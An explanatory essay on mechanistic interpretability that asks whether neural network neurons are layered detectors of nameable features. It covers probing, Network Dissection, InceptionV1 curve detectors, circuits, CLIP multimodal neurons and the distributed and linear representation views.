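# Are neural networks layered pattern-detectors? What learned features represent and how far they match human categories

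## What the layered pattern-detector picture says

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through successive layers of simple arithmetic units. Its designers choose how many units there are and how they connect, but an automatic training process determines what each unit responds to. Anyone who wants to know what the finished network has learned therefore has to examine its internals. The field that does this is called mechanistic interpretability.

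The usual account of neural networks treats their layers as detectors. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three founders of deep learning (the use of networks with many layers), gave the standard version in a *Nature* review. In a network that classifies images, they wrote, the first layer typically represents whether there is an edge at a given place and angle. The second detects motifs, which are arrangements of edges. The third may combine motifs into parts of familiar objects, and later layers detect objects as combinations of parts.

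In the pattern-detector picture, a network is made of layers of units, each unit signals the presence of some characteristic, and later layers build on earlier ones. Researchers disagree about how much of this holds for trained networks, especially large language models, the networks behind chatbots. The debate reopened in October and November 2026, when several groups argued that single units are far easier to interpret than researchers had generally come to believe.

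### Neurons, layers and training

A network that recognizes handwritten digits is small enough to describe completely. *But what is a Neural Network?*, from Grant Sanderson's mathematics series 3Blue1Brown, builds one up piece by piece. The input is 784 numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel in a 28 by 28 grid. The output is ten numbers, one per digit, and the largest is the network's answer. The network has two layers of 16 neurons each between the input and output, called hidden layers because they are neither.

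A neuron, or unit, is one number in a hidden layer, and its value on a given input is its activation. To get that value, the program multiplies each number in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant (the bias), and puts the total through a nonlinear function $f$:

$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$

The bias acts as a threshold. With a bias of −10, the weighted sum has to pass 10 before the neuron becomes meaningfully active. Older networks mostly used the logistic function for $f$, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Many later ones use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a nonlinear function like these, any stack of layers would amount to a single linear operation.

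A neuron can detect a pattern using only its weights, which determine the pattern it responds to, and a bias, which sets how much of that pattern must be present. In an invented example, a ReLU neuron has weights of +1 on three pixels in a row, −1 on the three pixels above them and the three below, and a bias of −2. A bright line on a dark background gives 3 − 2 = 1, so the neuron is active. A bright blob covering all nine pixels gives 3 − 6 − 2 = −5, which the ReLU turns into 0.

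The activations of a layer form a vector, a list of numbers that one can also treat as a point in space. Sixteen neurons, for example, give a point in sixteen-dimensional space. One can describe the same numbers as sixteen detectors, some of them on, or as a single point in that space, and much of the disagreement is about which description explains more.

Training sets the network's weights without instructions to detect edges, loops or parts of objects. The program runs a small batch of labelled examples through the network and measures the error in the outputs as a single number. It then works out whether a tiny increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Backpropagation, an application of the chain rule from calculus, makes this calculation efficient by working backwards from the output layer. The program repeats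 the cycle until the error stops falling.

Sanderson presented "edges, then loops, then digits" only as a hope. His follow-up, *Analyzing our neural network*, reports what training produced. The network classifies about 96% of new images correctly, but the weights leading into its first hidden layer look almost random, with some loose blobs and no little edges. Given random noise, it confidently answers 5. This is one small network of a kind that dates from the 1980s and 1990s. It was trained only on centred digits of one size, and its design ignores which pixels are neighbours. LeCun and his co-authors had convolutional networks in mind, which apply the same small filter at every position in the image and so are much more likely to learn local patterns such as edges. Still, the digit network shows that a network can work without containing a tidy hierarchy of detectors.

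There is still a good reason to use several layers. Two photographs of Samoyeds, which are white, rather wolf-like dogs, may share very few pixels if the poses and surroundings differ, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against similar backgrounds may match closely. LeCun and colleagues point out that a linear classifier working on raw pixels could not tell the wolf from the dog while also grouping the two dogs together. A stack of layers can do this by gradually discarding pose and lighting and amplifying the differences between the animals. This supports transforming the image in stages, but it doesn't show whether the intermediate stages contain anything a person would recognise. In the same review, LeCun and colleagues also describe hidden layers without referring to detectors, as distorting the input space until a flat boundary can separate the categories.

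### The residual stream

In the digit network each layer replaces the one before. Language models mostly use a different design, the transformer, in which layers add to a shared record. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularised a way of thinking about these vectors as a residual stream: a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write the step from one layer to the next in a form that comes down to

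$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + A_\ell + M_\ell$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream entering layer $\ell$. $A_\ell$ is the output of the attention part, which moves information between tokens. $M_\ell$ is the output of the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token separately. The formula leaves out a rescaling step.

A transformer's neurons, in the sense above, are in its MLP layers. Each MLP layer takes weighted sums of the numbers in the stream, applies a nonlinear function to each sum, and adds a weighted combination of the results back into the stream. It typically has many more neurons than the stream has dimensions. Because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, it makes sense to ask what a single neuron responds to. No operation singles out the individual coordinates of the residual stream in this way, so one could rotate its coordinate system and adjust the weights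 that read from and write to it without changing the computation.

Because each layer adds its output to what came before, the vectors at any point are the original token vectors plus the contributions of every layer so far. A layer can therefore build on the one just before it, but doesn't have to. A neuron in layer 30 can use something that layer 2 added, or the original input, as long as nothing in between has cancelled it.

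### Information present and information used

All the information a network could extract from a photograph is already in the pixels. A powerful enough classifier trained on raw pixels can tell cats from dogs, but this doesn't show that the input layer represents cats. It would be the same mistake to conclude that any later layer represents cats just because a classifier trained on its activations can tell them from dogs, though the mistake is much harder to spot there.

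The standard tool for finding information in activations is a probe, which is a small, usually linear classifier. Researchers train it to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from a layer's activations. If the probe is accurate, the information can be recovered from those activations. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists some of what probes have recovered from language models, including the grammatical structure of sentences, whether a statement is true, and the correct answer in cases where the model's output was a hallucination. The paper stresses that a probe measures whether information is available, not whether the network uses it.

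Barez and colleagues explain why a probe can score well on a property the network doesn't use. The probe may pick up something that only correlates with the property, as a word's frequency correlates with its part of speech. The information may be left over from an earlier step and unused by later layers. A sufficiently flexible probe may even fit noise. To guard against this, researchers can run a control task, in which they give the inputs random labels, train the same kind of probe on those, and subtract its accuracy from the original score. A hypothetical probe that scored 95% on the real labels and 90% on random ones would show very little about the network.

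To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to intervene. Elazar and colleagues, in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), proposed removing the property from the activations and measuring what this does to the network's main task. In the simplest case the probe reads the property along a single direction $w$, meaning a fixed combination of neurons that one can treat as an axis in the space of activations. The removal subtracts from the activation vector $h$ whatever part of it lies along that axis:

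$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$

If $h$ is (3, 4) and $w$ is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The first coordinate, which carried the property, is now 0, and the second is unchanged. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out the full test for grammar. It checks whether the model contains grammatical information, whether the model predicts the next word less well once that information is removed, whether this drop in performance is bigger than the drop from removing the same amount of random information, and whether restoring the grammatical information brings performance close to its original level.

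A drop in performance that passes these checks is decent evidence that the network uses the property. The absence of a drop is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the same output in another way. Removal can also leave some of the property behind or damage neighbouring properties, so the 2025 paper uses newer removal methods intended to be more precise. Two related tests are ablation, which replaces a unit's activation with zero or with its average, and activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another to see whether the output changes accordingly.

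An internal state counts as a representation only if it carries information about something and the network uses it to produce its output. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. Researchers differ over whether a neuron, a direction or some larger structure carries a feature, and a fair amount of the apparent disagreement is only about how to use the word "feature".

### Bleggs and rubes

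Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and AI, gives a toy example of the pattern-detector picture that is concrete enough to calculate with in his 2008 essay *Disguised Queries*. A factory worker sorts objects from a conveyor belt. "Bleggs" are blue, egg-shaped and furred, and contain vanadium. "Rubes" are red, cube-shaped and smooth, and contain palladium. Almost all bleggs glow faintly in the dark and almost no rubes do. About 2% of bleggs contain palladium instead. These go into the rube bin because the objects are sorted for their metal, but they glow about as often as other bleggs. So whether a blue egg full of palladium "is a blegg" depends on whether the worker wants to know which bin to put it in or whether it will glow in the dark.

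*Neural Categories* describes two networks that could predict an object's unobserved characteristics from the observed ones. Both networks have one unit for each of five characteristics: colour, shape, texture, glow and metal content. A unit's value is positive for the blegg-like version of its characteristic and negative for the rube-like version.

Network 1 links every characteristic to every other. It learns by Hebb's rule, which strengthens the link between two units that are often active together. An example input is an object that is furred, egg-shaped and reddish purple (a colour value of −2/3), with glow and metal unspecified. Activation passes back and forth along the links until the network settles, with glow and metal both strongly positive. The category "blegg" exists only as a state that the whole network tends to settle into, since no unit stands for it.

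Network 2 has a sixth unit in the centre, for the category, and links each characteristic only to that unit. The observed characteristics set the central unit, which sets the unobserved ones, all in a single pass. Yudkowsky preferred this design on practical grounds. Network 1 can oscillate or take a long time to settle, and it counts evidence twice when a suspicion of glow strengthens a suspicion of vanadium, which strengthens the suspicion of glow. It also needs more links. For five characteristics, Network 1 needs ten links and Network 2 needs five; for a hundred, Network 1 needs 4,950 and Network 2 needs 100.

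One reader objected that these diagrams are not neural networks, only graphs of the connections between observable characteristics. That seems right, and it means Network 2 illustrates the pattern-detector picture but is not evidence for it. Somebody chose the characteristics and named every unit, including the one in the middle. The hidden units of a trained network come without names, and the question is whether any names would fit them.

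In *Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes*, Yudkowsky pointed out that Network 2 is mathematically equivalent to a naive Bayes classifier if its central unit uses the logistic function and each weight is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is for one class than for the other. A naive Bayes classifier assumes that once you know the class, the characteristics give no further information about one another. The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Learning* explains that the role of a class in such classifiers is to predict the features of its members.

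Here is the calculation for a blue, egg-shaped object that contains palladium. The figures are invented, except for the 2% of bleggs that contain palladium, which comes from the story.

- Before any observation, blegg and rube are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1.
- Blue is nine times as likely for a blegg as for a rube, and so is egg-shaped. The odds rise to 81 to 1.
- Palladium is 49 times as likely for a rube. (That is 98% against 2%, if rubes mirror bleggs.) The odds drop to 81 to 49, and the probability of blegg is 81/130, or about 0.62.

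The central unit computes the same probability by adding logarithms. Colour and shape contribute 2.20 each and palladium contributes −3.89, for a sum of about 0.50, which the logistic function turns into 0.62. So the central unit is an ordinary neuron, which applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum. Its activation is the probability that the object is a blegg.

If 95% of bleggs glow and 5% of rubes do, Network 2 predicts a glow with probability 0.62 × 0.95 + 0.38 × 0.05, or about 0.61. But in the story these objects glow about as often as other blue eggs. Without the palladium evidence, the odds stay at 81 to 1, the probability of blegg is 0.99, and the same calculation gives 0.94. Network 2's prediction is much too low because metal content is evidence about the category but not about whether a blue egg glows, and the glow unit receives only the category probability. Because all the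 evidence is reduced to that one number, the network loses the dependency between surface and glow.

The fix is another hidden unit that takes colour and shape as inputs, but not metal, and feeds into the glow prediction. A network could learn this unit in training, because errors in predicting glow would push the weights towards it. It is less obvious what to call the unit. "Looks like a blegg" would do, but nobody at the factory had that category before the exceptions turned up.

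Yudkowsky gave a harder case. Suppose that sea-blue colour and spheroid shape are each strong evidence of vanadium when found alone, but always indicate palladium when found together. No weighted sum of the two can express this, since if each one raises the score for vanadium, both together raise it more. An extra ReLU unit with a weight of 1 on each characteristic and a bias of −1 is active only when both are present. If each characteristic then adds 2 to the vanadium score and the extra unit subtracts 6, the score is correctly 2 for either characteristic alone and −2 for both together. Hidden units are useful because they can detect combinations like this one, and only some useful combinations will be things people talk about.

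### Four claims in one picture

Network 2 fits the pattern-detector picture so neatly that it is easy to miss how many separate things the picture asserts. There are at least four:

- The unit claim says that the single neuron is what does the detecting.
- The naming claim says that what it detects matches a category people have, or could readily name.
- The layering claim says that later layers assemble complex features from simpler ones in earlier layers.
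- The detection claim says that a representation is a list of which characteristics are present, and how strongly.

Any of these claims can be false while others are true. In Network 1, "blegg" is as good a name for the category as it is in Network 2, but no single unit represents the category, so the naming claim holds and the unit claim fails. Sanderson's digit network is nearly the reverse. Each neuron in its first hidden layer responds to a definite pattern of pixels that anyone can display, but the patterns are blobs that nobody has a word for.

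The layering claim is independent of both. Given how the residual stream works, every neuron in a transformer could have a good name and still read directly from the input. A later commenter on *Neural Categories* recalled that in 2008 many people assumed a network had to form hierarchical logical circuits to work well. That assumption looked dated after the success in 2015 of ResNets, image networks in which each layer by default changes its input only slightly.

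The detection claim is the vaguest, because "how strongly" can describe many kinds of value. The colour value of −2/3 in the blegg example records where an object lies between red and blue, and calling that a weak detection of blue or a strong detection of red does little harm. The hour on a clock face is harder to describe this way, because eleven is next to twelve and twelve is next to one. A network that arranged the hours around a circle would record the time by position on the circle, and no hour would be present to a greater degree than the others. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, in *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), still describe features in one layer combining into more abstract features in the next. But they see the main advantage of using vectors as similarity, which a bare list of detected characteristics does not show. If the vectors for Tuesday and Thursday are close together, they will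 have similar effects on the rest of the network, and what it learns about one day will carry over to the other.

Researchers who study trained networks hold roughly four views of what those networks learn. The first group, closest to the textbook account, holds that individual neurons detect features people can name, and points to particular units in image and language models that appear to do so. A second group argues that features are directions spread across many neurons, perhaps because networks store more features than they have dimensions (the superposition hypothesis). A third group disputes the idea of detection, at least for some quantities, and describes representations as curves and surfaces in activation space, called manifolds, where a point's position encodes the quantity's value. A fourth group mainly disputes the claim that people can name the features, because they think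 much of what networks learn is real and reusable but matches no human category. Barez and colleagues allow for this possibility by defining a concept so that it need not have a natural human description.

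## The case that neurons detect nameable features

The idea of recognising things with layers of detectors is decades older than today's networks. In 1959 the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge described Pandemonium, a design for a program that could recognise letters and other patterns. He pictured its parts as demons. Each feature demon checks for one simple characteristic, such as a horizontal bar. Each letter also has a demon, which shouts louder the more of that letter's characteristics are found. A final demon picks the letter whose demon is shouting loudest.

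In the same year, the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Many of the cells responded to a bar or edge at one angle. By 1962 they had distinguished simple cells, which respond to an edge in one place, from complex cells, which respond to it anywhere in a small area. They proposed that a complex cell gets its input from several simple cells with the same preferred angle. In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow turned findings like these into a general theory, the "neuron doctrine", which made both the unit claim and the naming claim about brains. It held that perception depends on a fairly small number of active high-level neurons, each standing for something about as complex as what a word stands for.

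Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron (1980) put Hubel and Wiesel's scheme into a computer model. It alternated layers that detect local patterns with layers that tolerate small shifts in position, and it learned to tell numerals apart despite distortions. LeCun and others later used backpropagation to train networks with a similar layout. So by the time researchers could look inside large image networks, they already expected to find detectors there, which is a good reason to ask for more evidence than a few suggestive pictures.

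### How to find out what a neuron responds to

Most of the evidence comes from convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position. Each neuron therefore produces a map of activations, with high values wherever its pattern appears.

The quickest way to find out what a neuron detects is to run a large set of photographs through the network and look for what the ones that activate it most have in common. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron whose top photographs include many clocks because it responds to the curve of their rims. This method can therefore mislead, since someone looking at those photographs could easily conclude that the neuron detects clocks.

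Feature visualisation avoids this problem by making an image from scratch. Erhan and colleagues introduced the core idea in 2009, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, explain how to make it work. The program starts with random noise, calculates how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the neuron's activation $a$, and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it:

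$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$

Here $x$ is the image and $\eta$ is a small step size. The program repeats this update many times. The calculation is much like training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change.

Without constraints, this produces an image full of fine, meaningless noise that still activates the neuron strongly. Researchers may therefore penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or randomly shift, rotate and rescale the image before each step so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. They can also restrict the search to images that a separate image-generating model could produce. This gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it hard to know which parts reflect the neuron and which come from the other model.

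A single picture may also show only one of the things a neuron responds to. *Feature Visualization* therefore generates several images at once, optimising them to differ from one another. For one neuron, the ordinary method gave what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. The varied images all showed fur, but some had no eyes. This fits the photographs that activated the neuron, one of which was of a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur.

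Everything in an image optimised to activate a neuron is there because it raised the activation, so the image provides causal evidence that a collection of photographs cannot. Photographs show how the neuron behaves on ordinary inputs, so the two work best together. However, later studies have questioned how reliably optimised images indicate ordinary behaviour.

### Network Dissection

With both methods, somebody still has to look at pictures and think of a word. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced that judgement with a score. They assembled a dataset, Broden, that covers 1,197 visual concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, mostly with the exact pixels marked. The procedure for a unit $k$ and a concept $c$ is:

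1. Record the unit's activation at every position in every image, and find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of these values exceed.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold. Call this region $M_k(x)$.
3. Compare it with $L_c(x)$, the region that carries the label $c$, by dividing the area they share by the area they cover between them.

Summed over the images, this gives the intersection over union, or IoU:

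$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$

Suppose a unit marks 300 pixels, lamps cover 500, and 200 pixels are in both regions. Together the regions cover 600 pixels, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 200/600, or 0.33. Each unit gets the label of the concept with the highest IoU, and it counts as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

A threshold of 0.04 is low, since two regions of equal size reach it by sharing only about 8% of their area. It is still well above chance, because two unrelated regions that each cover 0.5% of the pixels would score about 0.0025. The method also lowers scores, because a region limited to the strongest activations can't cover much of a large object. A score of 0.04 is therefore evidence that a unit is associated with lamps, but not that it responds to every lamp and nothing else. The best units score much higher.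 *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, reports bus and airplane detectors with scores above 0.25.

In the longer study, people also described the units of a version of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. AlexNet is an image classifier from 2012 with five convolutional layers. A unit counted as interpretable if other raters accepted the description.

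| Layer | Interpretable units | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

The textbook account predicts the trend from colours and textures to objects, and people accepted a description for about three-quarters of the units in the last of these layers. For the interpretable units in layer 5, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In layer 1 the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse partly because a unit that responds to something Broden has no label for will score badly, however clear its pattern is.

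What the units detect also depends on the network's task. Zhou and colleagues found almost no colour detectors in a network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs, which is unsurprising because its inputs have no colour. Networks trained on scenes had more object detectors than networks trained to classify objects, perhaps because recognising a scene means recognising several objects in it.

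### Rotating the activation space

Szegedy and colleagues had earlier reported that random combinations of neurons looked just as meaningful as individual neurons. If so, individual neurons would not be special, and a researcher could find a "lamp detector" along almost any direction in activation space. Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer. They multiplied the activation vector by a random rotation matrix, treated each coordinate of the result as a unit, and ran Network Dissection again.

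Suppose one neuron detects lamps, with activation $l$, and another detects planes, with activation $p$. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates $(l+p)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(p-l)/\sqrt{2}$. The first is high for both lamps and planes, so it is a poor detector of either. The rotation loses no information, because reversing it recovers $l$ and $p$ exactly.

After a full random rotation of the 256 units, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, even though the rotated activations could support exactly the same classifications. In the longer study, Zhou and colleagues checked this by retraining the later layers, and the network reached 51.9% accuracy on the original activations and 51.7% on the rotated ones.

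This is the best early support for the unit claim, because it shows that features line up with neurons far more often than chance would predict. But it compares neurons only with random directions, and some carefully chosen directions might match concepts better than neurons do. The retraining result also shows that a network can be accurate without this alignment. The alignment also depends on training details. Batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations during training, left AlexNet's accuracy almost unchanged but substantially reduced the number of detectors.

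### Removing units and switching them on

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even in the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of units have an overlap score above 0.04 for any concept. It adds that overlap doesn't show whether the network uses a unit for a concept, and calls for ablation studies to test this.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines a VGG-16 network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Although the training data had no labels for objects, unit 150 in the last convolutional layer responded to airplanes. On a separate set of photographs, a simple threshold on that unit's activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

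To see what the units contribute, the researchers set some of them to zero and measured how well the network could still tell each kind of scene from all the others. The four units that mattered most for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four, out of 512, cut ski-resort accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy across all scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Removing the other 492 instead left ski-resort accuracy at 77.7%. The other scene categories followed the same pattern.

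This shows that the network recognises a given scene using a small set of units, and that the most important of them can have sensible names. It doesn't quite show that the snow unit matters because it detects snow. Bau and colleagues chose the units by their effect on accuracy and looked at the labels afterwards, and a unit that qualifies as a snow detector may also contribute something else.

More direct evidence comes from networks that generate images, where researchers chose units by label. In a network that draws churches, removing the 20 units that best matched trees reduced the area of trees by 53.3% and left the buildings intact, with plausible walls and windows where the trees had been. Switching on 20 door units added a door to a building but almost never to a tree or the sky. These units represent doors and trees in a way the network uses, although they don't detect anything in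 the usual sense because they are active before the image exists. In a network that draws kitchens, however, a window unit often stayed inactive in images with large windows, so other units must also be able to produce windows.

### Curve detectors

The best-tested neurons of this period are ten in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, that each respond to curves at a particular orientation. The network was trained to sort photographs into a thousand categories, none of which is "curve". Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) chose these neurons as a test case in *Zoom In* because researchers already agreed that networks contain edge detectors but disagreed about anything more complex. *Zoom In* offers seven kinds of evidence that the neurons detect curves, and *Curve Detectors* examines that evidence in detail.

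Feature visualisation produces curves every time, even when the program rewards varied images. Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 patches of photographs by hand, without seeing how strongly they activated one of the neurons, number 379. The patches that activated it most strongly were curves at the expected orientation. Weaker activations came from curves that were too flat or slightly turned, and the most negative values, before the ReLU set them to zero, came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away.

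Strong activations are rare, though. The neuron is active in about 11% of cases, usually only weakly, and Cammarata could see no curve in many of the weak cases. To measure how much the weak cases matter, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied each activation level by how often it occurs, so that an activation of 500 in one case out of a thousand counts as much as an activation of 5 in one case out of ten. By that measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and found that some apparently unrelated patches did contain faint curves. That explanation is plausible, but 55% is modest for the best-studied neurons in the field.

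When the researchers rotated the photographs, one neuron's activation fell as its neighbour's rose, so the ten neurons behave like a family of detectors for the same shape. They also drew artificial curves, which let them vary radius, angle and colour separately. The best drawings activated a neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average, and colour and brightness made little difference. Sharp corners activated the neurons less, and the activation grew as the corners became rounder. However, barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

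The remaining evidence comes from the weights. The layer before mixed3b also has curve detectors, though cruder ones. Each one connects to a mixed3b neuron through a 5 by 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. When the two neurons prefer similar orientations, the positive weights form a curve. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence for small pieces of curve along the path of a longer curve. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path. Across mixed3b neurons, the whole pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation. In later layers, the neurons that take input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and other shapes that contain curves.

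If this account is right, it should be possible to write the weights by hand. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this by building a small artificial network from their description of the algorithm, without copying the trained weights. Its neurons responded to drawn curves in roughly the same way as the originals across a range of radii and orientations. A wrong or badly incomplete explanation would probably not have produced a working detector. But the match is approximate, and *Zoom In* acknowledges many smaller weights whose role nobody understood.

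Later researchers have kept the finding but reconsidered whether single neurons are the right unit for describing it. The ten neurons leave gaps in the range of orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) looked for the missing detectors using a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. It found that some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help represent interpretable features. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) goes further and treats both the neurons and the autoencoder's directions as fragments of one continuous representation of orientation.

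Curves are also an easy case for the naming claim because people already had a word for them. Another family of early neurons in InceptionV1 responds to fine detail on one side and smooth, blurry texture on the other. Nobody had predicted these neurons, which Olah and colleagues named high-low frequency detectors and suggested help to find the edges of objects against an out-of-focus background. These detectors fit only the weaker form of the naming claim, that people can readily describe a feature once somebody has found it.

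### Cars from windows, heads from snouts

In the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Chris Olah compared a network to a computer program whose variables have lost their names. Once researchers know that one neuron detects windows and another detects wheels, they can read the weights between neurons as steps in a program. A small set of these connected neurons is called a circuit.

The clearest example in *Zoom In* is a car detector in the middle layers of InceptionV1. Its weights from a window detector in the previous layer are positive near the top of the grid, and its weights from a wheel detector are positive near the bottom. The car detector is therefore most active when windows appear above wheels.

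Dog heads have a more elaborate circuit, which spans four layers. InceptionV1 has separate pathways of neurons for heads facing left and heads facing right, rather than just detecting any jumble of fur, eyes and snout. Each pathway has negative weights to the other, so strong evidence for one suppresses the other. Neurons in later layers have positive weights from both pathways and respond to a head facing either way. Neurons for a head joined to a neck respond only if the head is on the correct side of the neck. Some more direct connections bypass the two pathways. This explanation is based on reading the weights, and Olah and colleagues left testing it by editing them to later work.

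*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) tested a similar idea by removing connections in AlexNet. It examined a neuron that responds to concentric circles to find which weights the neuron needs for different pieces of a circle. Arcs at different rotations depended on separate sets of weights, while arcs at the same rotation but different sizes shared a set. We would expect this if the neuron assembles circles from arcs.

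These circuits support a strong form of the layering claim, because their weights combine simpler features into more complex ones. They also show why the naming claim matters in practice, since without names for the earlier neurons, a grid of weights would be 25 numbers with no obvious meaning.

### One neuron for photographs, drawings and names

A dog-head neuron responds to things that look somewhat alike, but a neuron in the human brain can respond to both pictures of a person and the person's written name. In 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported single neurons in the medial temporal lobe that respond to particular people. *Neuron Interpretation*, a set of course notes from Bau Lab, describes one that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, including in costume as Catwoman, to drawings of her, and to her written name, but not to other famous actors.

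*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports similar neurons in CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. The best-known example, neuron 244 in the second-to-last layer of one version, responds to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comics and drawings of the character, and to images of the word "spider". The paper contrasts it with a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to photographs of faces but not much to drawings of them. CLIP also has a neuron for the television series *Friends*, which responds to the actress Jennifer Aniston.

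A photograph of a man in a red suit and a printed word have almost no visual pattern in common, so a shared texture or outline can't explain these responses. The inputs do share a subject, which makes this the strongest early evidence that a neuron can correspond to a human concept. It's less clear that a network would learn such concepts without human guidance. CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, and training a network to match pictures of Spider-Man with text about him favors linking the two.

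The neurons' names are also imprecise. The "Spider-Man" neuron responds to real spiders as well. Goh and colleagues noticed that for some neurons, the images that produce medium activations differ in kind from those that produce strong ones, so a label based on the strongest examples may not hold for the rest. Because CLIP could read text in images, writing the wrong word in an image could make CLIP misclassify it.

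### How typical the examples are

After thousands of hours studying neurons, Olah and colleagues judged that a neuron or direction was typically understandable, but they did not base this on a count. The researchers picked the curve, car and dog-head neurons because they made good examples. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve neurons and ended up spending months. A broader catalogue, *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, covers early layers, where features are closest to the pixels and easiest to check. Network Dissection surveyed whole layers, but with a lenient threshold and a fixed list of words.

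Nearly all of this evidence also comes from images. Researchers had found single units that track tense or sentiment in text, but nothing like the curve study existed for a language model. *Zoom In* offered what it called anecdotal evidence that different networks learn the same features. Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors appeared in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network as well as in InceptionV1.

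Some neurons in InceptionV1 do not match a single nameable feature, such as one that responds to both cats and cars. The car detector built from windows and wheels also has no counterpart in the next layer, where the weights spread the car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Partly because of cases like this, Olah and colleagues defined a feature as a direction and treated the single neuron as a common special case.

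## The case that features are directions spread across neurons

A single neuron is the simplest kind of direction, with a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on every other neuron in the layer. Researchers who take directions as the basic unit keep most of the pattern-detector picture. They still think the network detects features, often ones with names, and drop only the claim that the basic unit is the individual neuron. The strength of one feature depends on many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many features.

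The idea predates deep learning. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart described distributed representation, in which a concept is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many concepts. Ten on/off units can represent ten concepts if each concept has its own unit, but they have 1,024 possible patterns. However, concepts with overlapping patterns can interfere with each other. If two are present at once, their combined activity may look like the pattern for a third.

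That year Hinton also showed that a network could learn distributed representations by itself. The network learned concepts of people in two family trees, and Barez and colleagues point out that individual neurons encoded interpretable features of those concepts. Single units tracked features such as nationality and generation. A person can therefore be represented by a pattern across units while each of the person's characteristics has its own unit, so whether a representation counts as distributed depends on what you take it to represent.

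Paul Smolensky, also in 1986, pointed out that a network's state can be described by the activity of each unit or by how strongly each meaningful pattern is present. The two descriptions are interchangeable only in a purely linear network.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The current version of the idea is the linear representation hypothesis. It treats a layer's activation vector $h$ as roughly a sum of feature strengths times feature directions:

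$h \approx x_1w_1 + x_2w_2 + \dots + x_nw_n$

Here $w_i$ is the fixed direction for feature $i$, and $x_i$ is how strongly that feature is present in the input. For any given input, most $x_i$ are zero. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of a headline about Djokovic overwhelming Nadal in the Wimbledon final. The headline's active features might include tennis, each of the two players, England and a decisive victory.

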